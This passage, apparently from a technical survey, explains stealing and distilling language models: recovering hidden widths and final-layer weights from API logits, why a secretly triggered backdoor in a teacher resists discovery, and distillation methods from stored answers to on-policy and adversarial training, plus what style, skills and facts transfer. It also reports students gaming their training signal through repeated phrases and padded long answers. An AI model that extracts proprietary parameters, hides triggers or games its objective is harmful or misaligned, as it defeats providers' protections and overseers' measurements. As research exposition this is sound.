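OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. The researchers extracted the final matrix only from ada and babbage, and both matrices nearly matched the real ones after the researchers accounted for the change of coordinates.

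Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same weakness independently in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 lists from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $1,000. Their raw estimate of its width was between 4,600 and 4,650. Because widths are traditionally powers of two, and faulty outputs can only raise the estimate, they guessed that the true width was 4,096. They also showed that later lists are cheaper to collect, because the first few thousand can be used to work out how to calculate some of a list's logits from the others. In the four-token example, C's logit is always the sum of A's and B's, and D's is always twice A's minus B's, so the logits of A and B are enough to calculate the other two.

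These methods recovered only one layer, the final matrix. In LLaMA 7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, that matrix has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, or 131 million parameters, about 2% of the total. The other layers compute the hidden vector for each prompt and contain most of what the model has learned. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to these layers, because they are not linear. Finlayson and colleagues thought that knowing the width would not help a competitor improve its own model.

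*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) shows how to recover further parameters of the last layer. Many models rescale their hidden vectors to nearly the same length, so the outputs lie on a high-dimensional ellipse, and fitting that ellipse gives these parameters.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to Carlini and colleagues' work. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that by July 2026, most commercial providers returned only the log-probability of the token the model actually wrote, and no longer allowed a logit bias. They showed that a model's width can still be estimated under these restrictions. Their method sends odd prompts that make the next token very unpredictable, and samples until many tokens have each appeared after every prompt. On 32 open models, its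 estimates of the width were off by 23% on average, and exactly right for four.

For models with billions of parameters, the method used more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost more than $200,000 at $1 per million. It also needs log-probabilities, which OpenAI no longer offers for GPT-6 Astra.

### A trigger that no search will find

Suppose a teacher behaves normally unless the prompt contains a secret string of eight lowercase letters, in which case it gives wrong answers. There are $26^8$ such strings, or about 209 billion. A developer who tries 100 million of them at random has about a 0.05% chance of finding the right one, and would have to try about 104 billion for an even chance. If the string had twelve letters, there would be about 95 quadrillion possibilities.

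Choosing queries more cleverly doesn't help. Each wrong string gets the same reply as it would from a teacher with no trigger, so trying it rules out only that string. Learning theorists call a function that singles out one input a singleton. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives singletons as a simple example of functions that nobody can learn efficiently from queries alone.

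This is consistent with Liu and Moitra's theorem, because the theorem's guarantee concerns the texts that the teacher is likely to write. A copy can satisfy it while behaving differently on a particular rare prompt. For example, a model might write eight random letters, followed by *y* if they spell the secret string and *n* if they don't. The theorem covers this model, whose rank is only 2 because all that matters at any point is whether the letters so far match. But a copy that always ends with *n* is wrong about only one text in 209 billion, so it meets the guarantee unless the developer demands an error smaller than that. For an error that small, the theorem allows the algorithm enough queries to search for the string.

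The argument also assumes that a partly correct string has no effect. If each correct letter, starting from the first, made the teacher slightly more likely to give a wrong answer, a developer who could see the teacher's probabilities would find the string one letter at a time, in at most 208 queries. Whether a partly correct string affects a trained network depends on how the network was trained, so the count of 209 billion applies only when such strings have no effect.

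### Functions that look random

A student that ignores the trigger still gets nearly every prompt right, but other functions are hard to predict even on ordinary inputs. A good encryption scheme combines each message with a secret key so that the result looks random to anyone without the key, and a neural network can compute functions of this kind. An algorithm that could learn to predict every such network from its answers would also break the encryption, so no such algorithm exists if the encryption is secure. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, some of these results hold even if the student can be any efficient program.

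Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024) proved in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that even networks with one hidden layer are hard to learn from random examples, if certain lattice problems, which are about grids of points in many dimensions, are as hard as cryptographers believe. A hidden layer is a layer of units between the input and the output, and large language models have dozens of them.

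Choosing the inputs makes some neural networks easier to learn, as it did with noisy parity. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) reports that an efficient algorithm can learn one-hidden-layer networks when it chooses its own inputs. For networks with two hidden layers, the paper proves that learning from random examples is hard under a different cryptographic assumption. It also shows that some neural networks remain hard to learn even when the learner chooses the inputs.

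These worst-case results prove that no method works for every network, so a guarantee has to assume some structure, such as low rank. They don't show that a network trained on ordinary text is hard to copy, and *From Approximation to Emergence* warns against reading them that way. A provider could build an encryption-like function into a model, but a student could fail to learn that function and still match the model on everything else.

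### Different weights, identical answers

Rescaling or reordering a network's units changes its parameters but not its answers, so a perfect copy of a model's behaviour may have different parameters. For some simple networks, the parameters can still be recovered. Bhattamishra and colleagues studied attention, the operation most language models use to combine information from different positions in a text. A simple version with a single "head" takes a sequence of vectors, gives each a weight, and returns one number based on their weighted average. If the sequence contains only one vector, its weight is 1, and the output reveals the parameters that turn the average into a number. With two vectors, the output reveals the weight on each, which gives one linear equation for the remaining parameters. For vectors of $d$ numbers, $d^2 + d$ queries are enough to recover all the parameters, or about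 16.8 million queries at a width of 4,096. However, the developer must be able to enter any vectors and read exact numbers, while a chatbot accepts only tokens and returns only text.

The guarantee does not hold for real models because they have many heads in each layer. Suppose two heads divide their attention in the same way and contribute 3 and 7 to a total of 10. If their contributions change to 5 and 5, and change by the same proportions for every other input, the total never changes. Bhattamishra and colleagues use this case to prove that queries cannot in general determine the weights of several heads. Extra assumptions can restore the guarantee, such as that the heads respond to entirely separate directions in the input.

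Reordering the units of a single 1,000-unit layer gives about $4 \times 10^{2567}$ equivalent models. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) adds that one can also swap whole attention heads.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, under standard conditions, if two models behave identically, a fixed linear map and a shift will convert the final hidden vectors of one model into those of the other. This matches what Carlini and colleagues could recover. The result does not determine how each model computes those vectors.

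Information that isn't in the answers, such as how the weights are stored, could narrow the possibilities. Companies often store weights as 4-bit or 8-bit numbers, which can take only 16 or 256 values. Carlini and colleagues point out that of all the versions of the final matrix that fit the logits, only one should consist entirely of permitted values. Finding it is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, though some cases may be easier.

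## How the student is trained: fixed answers and feedback on its own attempts

The simplest way to train a student is to collect the teacher's answers once and fine-tune the student on them. This works with any teacher that returns text, but the student is never trained to continue from its own mistakes. In other methods, the student writes its own attempts and the teacher judges or corrects them. The most direct of these methods need the teacher's probabilities, which aren't available for the leading closed models, so researchers have developed substitutes that work from text alone.

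### Training on stored answers

Supervised distillation has four steps:

1. **Assemble prompts.** The developer writes them, generates them with a model or takes them from real conversations.
2. **Collect answers.** The teacher answers each prompt once or several times.
3. **Filter.** If a program can check the answers, for example by running code or comparing a result with a known solution, the developer discards the wrong ones. Otherwise the developer can ask the same question many times and keep the most common answer, which amounts to a vote.
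4. **Train.** The student learns to predict each token of the remaining answers, with the loss described earlier. The tokens of the prompt don't count towards the loss.

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* describes a typical run, in which the student trained on 200,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, each paired with an answer from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat. The student went through the data three times in batches of 256, which makes about 2,400 updates to its weights.

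A vote is a poor filter when the teacher's most common answer is wrong. The arithmetic tutor answers 62 to "17 × 6" more often than 102, so a vote over a hundred answers would almost certainly keep 62. A program that does the multiplication would keep 102, and the student could become more accurate than its teacher. But a program that tests only the result also accepts faulty working that reaches the right number. And no program can check a reply to a child who is upset about homework.

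Training on more fixed answers also brings diminishing returns. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes training Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on a reasoning model's answers to 400,000 prompts. The student scored 60% on the 2024 AIME. After the first 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, its score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, and the company estimated that reaching 70% would take about 2 million prompts.

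Training on stored answers can even make a model worse when it has nothing to learn from them. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-32B on answers the model had written itself, and it became worse at following instructions. The company suggests that each batch differs by chance from the model's true distribution, so each update moves the model slightly. The stored answers then no longer match what the model would write, and the gap grows.

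### How small errors grow

Suppose a student makes a mistake on 1% of steps, and a task takes 50 steps. The chance of finishing without a mistake is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. The damage in the other 39% of cases depends on whether the student can recover. If it returns to the right course immediately, each mistake spoils one step. If its training data contained nothing like the situation after a mistake, it may get every later step wrong as well:

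| Steps in the task | Expected wrong steps if the student recovers at once | Expected wrong steps if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 37.2 |

When a task is twice as long, a student that recovers from its mistakes takes twice as many wrong steps, but one that doesn't recover takes about three and a half times as many. The factor would be close to four if mistakes were rarer.

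This problem is older than language models. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, studied programs that learn to drive a simulated car or play a video game by imitating an expert. Let $J$ be the total expected cost of a run of $T$ steps, with each step costing between 0 and 1. If the student disagrees with the teacher at a rate of $\epsilon$ in the situations that the teacher visits, then

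$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + T^2\epsilon$$

and in some tasks the extra cost really does grow with the square of the length. Their remedy, called DAgger, collects the teacher's advice in the situations that the student visits:

1. Train the student on the teacher's demonstrations.
2. Run the student and record every situation it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher what it would have done in each one.
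4. Add these answers to the data, retrain the student on everything, and go back to step 2.

After enough rounds, at least one of the students satisfies

$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single student of the chosen type could achieve over the situations visited, and $O(1)$ is a constant that doesn't grow with $T$. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. If the teacher can recover within a few steps, $u$ stays small even in long tasks, and the extra cost grows only linearly. If the teacher can't recover, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the extra cost grows quadratically again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth, even if it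 can query the teacher during training.

The argument against stored answers is weaker for language models than these bounds suggest. The quadratic bound assumes only a certain error rate per step, while language models minimise the logarithmic loss summed over the whole response. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves that with this loss, and a teacher that always acts the same way in the same situation, the number of demonstrations needed doesn't have to grow with the length of the task. Intuitively, a low summed loss makes the student's complete responses resemble the teacher's, so the student is unlikely to make an early mistake that leads to more mistakes. But a small student on a long task may never get its summed loss that low.

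### Having the teacher score each token

On-policy distillation is the equivalent of DAgger for text. The student writes a response, and the teacher, given the student's text up to each point, computes its own probabilities for the next token. The developer then has to choose how to measure the distance between the two distributions. Training on stored answers minimises the forward KL divergence, from the teacher $p$ to the student $q$. The reverse divergence swaps the two:

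$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_r q(r)\log\frac{q(r)}{p(r)}$$

It is an average over what the student writes, so computing it requires the teacher's probabilities for the student's text.

The two divergences favour different compromises when the student is too limited for an exact match. Suppose the arithmetic tutor explains multiplication by splitting 17 into 10 and 7 in 49.5% of its replies, uses column multiplication in 49.5%, and muddles the two in 1%. A weak student can either give all three equal probability or commit itself to splitting:

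| Student's probabilities for splitting, columns and muddle | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% each | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

The forward divergence favours the student that produces a muddle a third of the time, because the other student almost never uses columns. The reverse divergence favours that other student, which has nearly lost one of the teacher's methods but seldom writes something the teacher wouldn't. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) adds that the reverse divergence can stay low while the student matches the teacher's less likely tokens poorly. This is a serious drawback for anyone trying to copy the full range of a model's behaviour.

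Two groups brought these ideas to language models in 2023. In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) minimised the reverse divergence over whole responses, using students with 120 million to 7 billion parameters. The students could score well on this objective without answering well. Some repeated phrases that the teacher rated as highly probable. The total score also favoured short responses, which pushed the student towards writing nothing. The researchers corrected this by mixing the teacher's probabilities into the student's sampling with a weight of 20%, dividing the score of the remaining text by its length, and computing the immediate effect of each token exactly instead of estimating it from samples.

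Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, used a simpler procedure. It treats the student's text as fixed once written, then adjusts the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's, using the forward divergence, the reverse divergence or a compromise between them. They trained T5 models with 77 million to 800 million parameters from a 3-billion-parameter T5 teacher. On average, the students' gains were 2.1 times those from earlier distillation methods on summarising news, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on school arithmetic problems. With 5% of the news articles and no human-written summaries, the smallest student did better than one trained by the older method on all the articles and their summaries. No divergence was best for every task. The reverse divergence was much better than the forward one for following varied instructions,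 while the forward one did well on arithmetic. Moving from forward to reverse made the students' summaries less varied.

Thinking Machines Lab's version has four steps:

1. Load a teacher that can compute the probability of any given text.
2. Have the student write several responses to each prompt, and record the probability it gave to each token.
3. Have the teacher compute its probability for each of the same tokens.
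4. Give every token the score $\log p - \log q$, and use reinforcement learning to make tokens with high scores more likely and tokens with low scores less likely.

The average of this score over the student's samples is the negative of the reverse divergence. Suppose a student starts its working for "17 × 6" with "Add", which it gave a probability of 50% and the teacher gives 5%. The score is $\log(0.05/0.5)$, or −2.3. The tokens that complete the addition may score close to zero, because the teacher would also be likely to produce them after "Add". Thinking Machines Lab observed this when a student was asked how many ice cubes remained whole in a hot frying pan and treated the question as pure arithmetic. The student was penalized for the phrases that began the wrong line of thought, but not for the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them.

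By contrast, ordinary reinforcement learning gives one score for a whole response, which doesn't identify the mistake. This difference affects how much computing the training takes. Starting from the student that had scored 60% on the AIME, Thinking Machines Lab used on-policy distillation to reach 70% in about 150 updates, with some 77,000 prompts and four attempts at each. It calculates that reaching 70% by training on more stored answers would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computing, depending on whether the computing used to generate those answers is included. That estimate relies on the extrapolation to 2 million prompts, not on an actual training run. But the Qwen3 team measured a similar saving over reinforcement learning. From a starting score of 55.0%, on-policy distillation took their model to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning took it to 67.6% in 17,920.

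On-policy distillation can also restore behaviour that a model has lost in fine-tuning. When Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat, the model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the document score to 41%.

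The student has to be reasonably capable before it can learn from feedback on its own attempts. If it never produces a promising attempt, there is nothing useful to reinforce, so developers usually train it on stored answers first. A high score means only that the teacher assigns the text a high probability. Thinking Machines Lab calls the reverse divergence "unhackable" for this reason, but Gu and colleagues saw repeated phrases that were useless even though the teacher assigned them a high probability.

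### Substitutes for the teacher's probabilities

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* proposes replacing the teacher's hidden probabilities with a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output that gives each response $y$ a single score, $D(y)$. The method, generative adversarial distillation, works as follows:

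1. Collect one answer from the teacher to each prompt.
2. Warm up both networks by training the student on these answers and the discriminator to tell the two sources apart.
3. Have the student write eight responses to a prompt, and have the discriminator score them.
4. Use reinforcement learning to make the responses with above-average scores more likely.
5. Update the discriminator so that it scores the teacher's answer above the student's, then return to step 3.

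The discriminator's loss for each pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(D(y_{\text{teacher}}) - D(y_{\text{student}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The scoring model's loss is 0.69 when it gives the teacher's and student's responses the same score, and 0.13 when it scores the teacher's response two points higher. The student improves by closing the gap between the scores, which requires no further answers from the teacher.

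The discriminator must keep learning. When the researchers froze it, the student learned within about 300 updates that long responses scored higher, and began writing up to 1,300 tokens. The discriminator also needs the warm-up. Without it, a 7-billion-parameter student scored slightly lower than one trained only on stored answers.

*SODA* presents a cheaper alternative that does without a discriminator. Before training begins, the student answers every prompt once. The method assumes that each of these answers is worse than the teacher's. After a short warm-up on the teacher's answers, the student then trains on the pairs with direct preference optimization, a standard technique for teaching a model to prefer one response to another. For a teacher's answer $y^+$ and the student's original answer $y^-$, the loss is

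$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{q(y^+\mid x)}{q_w(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{q(y^-\mid x)}{q_w(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where $q_w$ is the student after its warm-up and $\beta$ controls how closely it stays to that version. The loss falls as the teacher's answer becomes more probable than it was after the warm-up, and the student's old answer less so.

Both papers used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as the judge. A score of 50 means that GPT-4o rated the responses as highly as its own. On held-out prompts from the same collection of conversations, where the teacher scored 51.7, the students scored:

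| Student | Before training | Stored answers | Adversarial | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | not reported |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 51.8 |

The score differences are small. Two students score above their teacher, GPT-5-Chat, but this is weak evidence that they are better. The judge was told to reward detail, and the adversarially trained 14-billion-parameter student wrote an average of 439 tokens, compared with the teacher's 329. In nearly all comparisons, human raters preferred the adversarial students to those trained on stored answers more than half the time, and preferred the latter less than 30% of the time. The students trained on stored answers shared more short word sequences with the teacher but scored lower,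 so they had picked up its phrasing more than its quality.

SODA matched or beat the adversarial method in 15 of 16 combinations of student and test. It trained Qwen2.5-7B on eight H100 graphics cards in about 4 hours, compared with 40 for the adversarial method, and used 27% less memory on each card. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 49.2 when its own answers served as the bad examples, 48.0 when a Llama model's answers were used instead, and 47.7 with deliberately poor answers from another OpenAI model.

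Replacing the student's original answers with fresh ones partway through training also lowered the score, to 48.5 or 47.8 depending on the timing. This need not contradict the case for on-policy feedback, because SODA labels every answer from the student as the worse one. By the middle of training, some of those answers are nearly as good as the teacher's, but the student still learns to avoid them. According to the paper, the method may also fail for students with 72 billion parameters or more, because their first answers can already rival the teacher's.

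The teacher can also grade the student's attempts. The student writes an attempt, the developer asks the teacher to mark it, and reinforcement learning makes highly marked attempts more likely. This needs only text, but every new attempt requires another query, and one mark gives little information about where a long answer went wrong. More detailed criteria help with the second problem. *TAD* (2026), a paper on training robots, describes a method called ROPD that compares the teacher's answers with the student's, derives a list of criteria for each prompt, and scores the student's attempts against it. A student trained on marks learns what the teacher approves of, which may differ from what the teacher would write. The arithmetic tutor might give full marks to 102 even though it usually answers 62.

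### Corrections in the student's own style

When the teacher corrects an attempt, the student gets more information than it would from a score, but the corrections are in the teacher's style. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, studied this problem in web agents, which are language models that operate a browser. Their teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and their students were three small open models. At each turn, an agent writes its thoughts, a plan, the number of the current step in the plan, a note to remember, and an action such as a click. Only the action affects the browser.

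They measure how foreign a correction $y^*$ is to the student by comparing it with the student's own text $y$ for the same step:

$$\Pi = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_i -\log q(y^*_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_i -\log q(y_i)$$

where each probability is conditional on the preceding text and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in $y$. If the student typically gives its own tokens a probability of 50% and the teacher's 10%, the difference is 1.6.

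Text that the student considers improbable has a high loss, so it has the most influence on training. Suppose a correction has 92 tokens of reasoning, each with a probability of 10%, and 8 tokens of action, each with a probability of 50%. The reasoning adds 212 to the loss and the action adds 5.5, which is under 3% of the total. The student would then mostly learn to copy the teacher's wording, although it failed because it clicked on the wrong thing. Ishmam and Marino found the same imbalance in GPT-5.5's real corrections.

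Their method, WebKD, keeps the teacher's decisions but makes the wording more familiar:

1. GPT-5.5 carries out the training tasks, and the student trains on its successful attempts.
2. The student tries the tasks itself.
3. For each failed attempt, GPT-5.5 finds the earliest wrong step.
4. GPT-5.5 rewrites that step and every later one, with three samples of the student's writing as a guide to style. Its instructions are to copy only the style and to leave its own decision unchanged.
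5. The student trains on the corrected steps.

The browser never carries out the corrections, so each one concerns a page that the student actually reached, as in DAgger. In one example, the student had just bought some juice and tried to search for the next product from the confirmation page. GPT-5.5's correction was to return to the shop's home page instead. GPT-5.5 also replaced the student's nested plan with a flat list of eight steps, but kept the nested format when it was given the samples.

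The final training step also gives more weight to the sentences that matter for the action. To measure how much a sentence matters, the researchers delete it and see how far the probability the student assigns to the correct action falls. In the shopping example, a sentence that restated the order code received a weight of 0.1, and the one explaining the return to the shop received 0.9. A penalty keeps the student's reasoning close to how it wrote before but leaves the action free to change.

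The table gives success rates on 103 test tasks, averaged over three runs. GPT-5.5 itself completed 70.9%.

| Student | Trained on GPT-5.5's successes | Best alternative tested | WebKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 29.8% | 30.4% (reinforcement learning) | 41.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 25.2% | 26.5% (reinforcement learning) | 34.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 29.4% | 34.3% (GPT-5.5 finishes failed attempts) | 39.8% |

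Each figure has a standard error of two to three points, so the gain over the best alternative is clear for the 4-billion-parameter student but uncertain for Gemma. Further tests on the smaller Qwen model isolate the effect of style. It scored 33.0% with corrections in GPT-5.5's own style, eight points less than with corrections in the student's style. When the student reworded the corrections itself, it scored only 25.9%, probably because the rewording damaged the reasoning.

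Training on improbable wording can still help. When Ishmam and Marino gave less weight to the tokens the student found least likely, without the penalty on its reasoning, the success rate was 33.0%, compared with 36.3% when all tokens counted equally. Some of the unlikely tokens evidently contained the correction.

The method needed only fifteen failed attempts to produce 392 training examples. The corrections made up 17% of the text sent to GPT-5.5, and its original demonstrations made up the rest. More passes through those demonstrations didn't help the 9-billion-parameter student, which stayed at about 25%. The choice of teacher mattered more. The 4-billion-parameter student reached 33.3% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as the editor and 26.9% with the smaller Qwen-3.8 27B. On live websites, every student completed fewer than 8% of the tasks.

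## What transfers from final answers: style, skills and facts

A student trained on a stronger model's final answers quickly learns to write like its teacher. It can also pick up a narrow skill if the answers contain enough examples. It gains few of the teacher's facts, because it can store only those that appear in the answers, and learning unfamiliar facts tends to make it less accurate about others. In 2023, copied style and narrow skills made some inexpensive students look nearly as good as ChatGPT, even though they had gained few of its facts.

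### Alpaca and Vicuna

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, March 2023) described a student model that cost less than $600. The researchers started with 175 tasks written by people and had text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 series, extend the list to 52,000 instructions with answers. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, for three hours on eight graphics cards. In a blind comparison, five of the researchers preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and the teacher's 89 times.

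Like its teacher, text-davinci-003, Alpaca tended to give shorter answers than ChatGPT. Taori and colleagues reported that it seemed to state falsehoods more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though the capital has been Dodoma since 1974.

Later that month, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) described a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA student trained for about $300 on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. GPT-4 scored each model's answers to 80 questions, giving each answer a mark out of ten, and Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's. That figure overstates how close the two were, since GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT's answer on 55% of the questions. LMSYS called the test "fun and non-scientific". It warned that GPT-4 was a poor judge of mathematics and code, and that Vicuna was weak at reasoning.

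### The False Promise study

Two months later, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such students more thoroughly in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens from public collections of ChatGPT's answers. These collections included about 50,000 conversations from the site that Vicuna's developers used.

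About 70 crowd workers compared student models with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts. They rated the best student's answer as equal to ChatGPT's or better about 70% of the time. But the ratings soon levelled off as the researchers added more data, and scores on standard tests didn't rise. On academic multiple-choice questions, factual questions and programming problems, the students did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse.

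The difference between the ratings and the scores came largely from style. The last column of this table compares a second ChatGPT answer with the first, which shows roughly how close any student could get:

| Measure | LLaMA before training | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
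| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

In one example, a user asks how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. ChatGPT and the student both give an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct and the student's is entirely wrong, but a rater who didn't know the subject would have trouble telling them apart.

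Gudibande and colleagues also trained students on a narrow set of answers. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the manner of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. The scores on that test were:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT answers | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual answers | 22 | 27 |

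ChatGPT scored 31, so the narrow data closed 5 of the 14 points between the smaller student and its teacher, and 7 of the 11 for the larger one. The students probably gained these points by learning to answer in a few words, using facts they already had from pretraining rather than new ones from ChatGPT. The test accepts only an exact match, and six thousand examples could cover only a tiny part of Wikipedia. The lower scores after broad training may also reflect chattier answers more than forgotten facts. Gudibande and colleagues attribute them to a mismatch between conversational data and the tests.

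"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" mainly concludes that students acquire a teacher's style well before its abilities, and that a better base model helps more than additional imitation data. Test scores rose steadily with larger base models but stayed flat when imitation data was added. The paper argues that matching ChatGPT across the board by imitation would take an enormous and far more varied dataset, closer in size to those used for pretraining. It also acknowledges that its experiments used only supervised training on data collected in simple ways, and that ChatGPT's own training data might have included some of the tests.

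### Why style, skills and facts behave differently

Broad data teaches style efficiently because a writing style consists of a few habits that recur in nearly every answer, such as how much to write, when to use a list and how confident to sound. If the arithmetic tutor begins every reply with "Good question!", a hundred replies on different topics give the student a hundred examples of this habit, and the student can apply it to topics that the developer never asked about.

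A narrow skill is a procedure that works on many inputs, so a student can learn to carry digits in addition without seeing every pair of numbers. But the examples have to show the steps. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter student on 10,000 answers from a 14-billion-parameter teacher. The student scored 67.8% on MATH500 when the answers included working, and 31.4% when Jiang removed it. Removing the explanations from programming answers didn't hurt the student's performance, probably because the code already shows the steps.

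A model can't learn one procedure that produces many unrelated facts. For example, knowing when one university opened doesn't reveal when another did. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates that a founding year holds about 9 bits of information, because there are about 500 plausible years and $\log_2 500 \approx 9$. A model has to store those bits separately for each institution.

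A model's size limits how many facts it can store, but the limit is high. In experiments with controlled datasets, *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that a language model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A 7-billion-parameter model could therefore store about 14 billion bits, more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined by the paper's estimate. A teacher with a trillion parameters could store about 143 times as much, so a 7-billion-parameter student could not store all the facts that such a teacher might contain.

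In practice, the developer would run out of data long before the student ran out of capacity. If each of Alpaca's 52,000 answers had contained ten facts that were new to the student, each worth 9 bits, they would have filled about 0.03% of its capacity. The rest of the teacher's knowledge would not have transferred, because no prompt covered it.

Li found evidence of the difference between facts and skills in ordinary open models. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions, on subjects from famous to very obscure, and tested 93 models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. The logarithm of a model's size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores, and newer models were not measurably better than older ones of the same size. On reasoning benchmarks, by contrast, Li cites an estimate that ability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. Better training methods can evidently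 fit more skill into the same number of weights, but not more facts. A small student may come close to a large teacher on a mathematics test and still answer far fewer questions about minor historical figures correctly.

### What happens when the answers contain unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning can add facts to a model, but the model learns them slowly and becomes more prone to hallucinate as it does. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured both effects in PaLM 2-S, a Google model. Their questions and answers came from Wikidata, a public database, rather than from a teacher model, but a student has the same problem whenever a stronger teacher's answers include facts the student never learned.

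The researchers first sorted the facts by whether the model already knew them. For each question, they used ten different prompts and collected the most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled answers from each. If all 170 answers were wrong, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions about other facts.

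The model did best after five to ten passes through the data. By then it had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown examples from the dataset made almost no difference to the score. With further training the model learned the unknown facts too, and its score on the test fell. A simple formula described the relationship well:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

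$K$ is the share of the dataset made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and $U$ is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half the facts in the dataset are unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score 40.6%, falling to 36.4% once it has also learned the unknown half.

The damage was greatest when Gekhman and colleagues trained the model only on unknown facts. When they stopped early, it still answered 95.6% of the questions in the best-known group correctly, but after 50 passes through the training data it answered only 55.8% correctly. They concluded that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use the facts it already has.

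Later experiments point to the same problem. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on facts about new individuals rapidly erased what it had learned about earlier ones, while it learned the new facts much more slowly. Mixing some of the old data into the training only partly prevented the loss. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a possible mechanism from earlier research, in which the words of a newly learned answer also become more probable in unrelated contexts.

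A developer can limit the damage by stopping training early or by removing answers that are unfamiliar to the student. Both methods also leave out much of the teacher's knowledge that the student lacked.

### How the two conclusions have held up

*Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (Hasan, 2026) supports the finding that style transfers early, though the transfer isn't complete. Hasan trained a Qwen and a Llama student on text from larger models of the same families. On new prompts, the Qwen student's answers became closer in meaning to its teacher's, with a similarity score of 0.862 after training, compared with 0.788 before. The Llama student's score rose by a similar amount, from 0.814 to 0.874. Hasan then had another model try to pick out the teacher's answer from each pair. Its advantage over guessing, where 0.5 would mean always being right, fell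 from 0.158 to 0.081 for the Qwen student. The remaining differences were most visible on technical questions, on altered versions of prompts, and in style and formatting.

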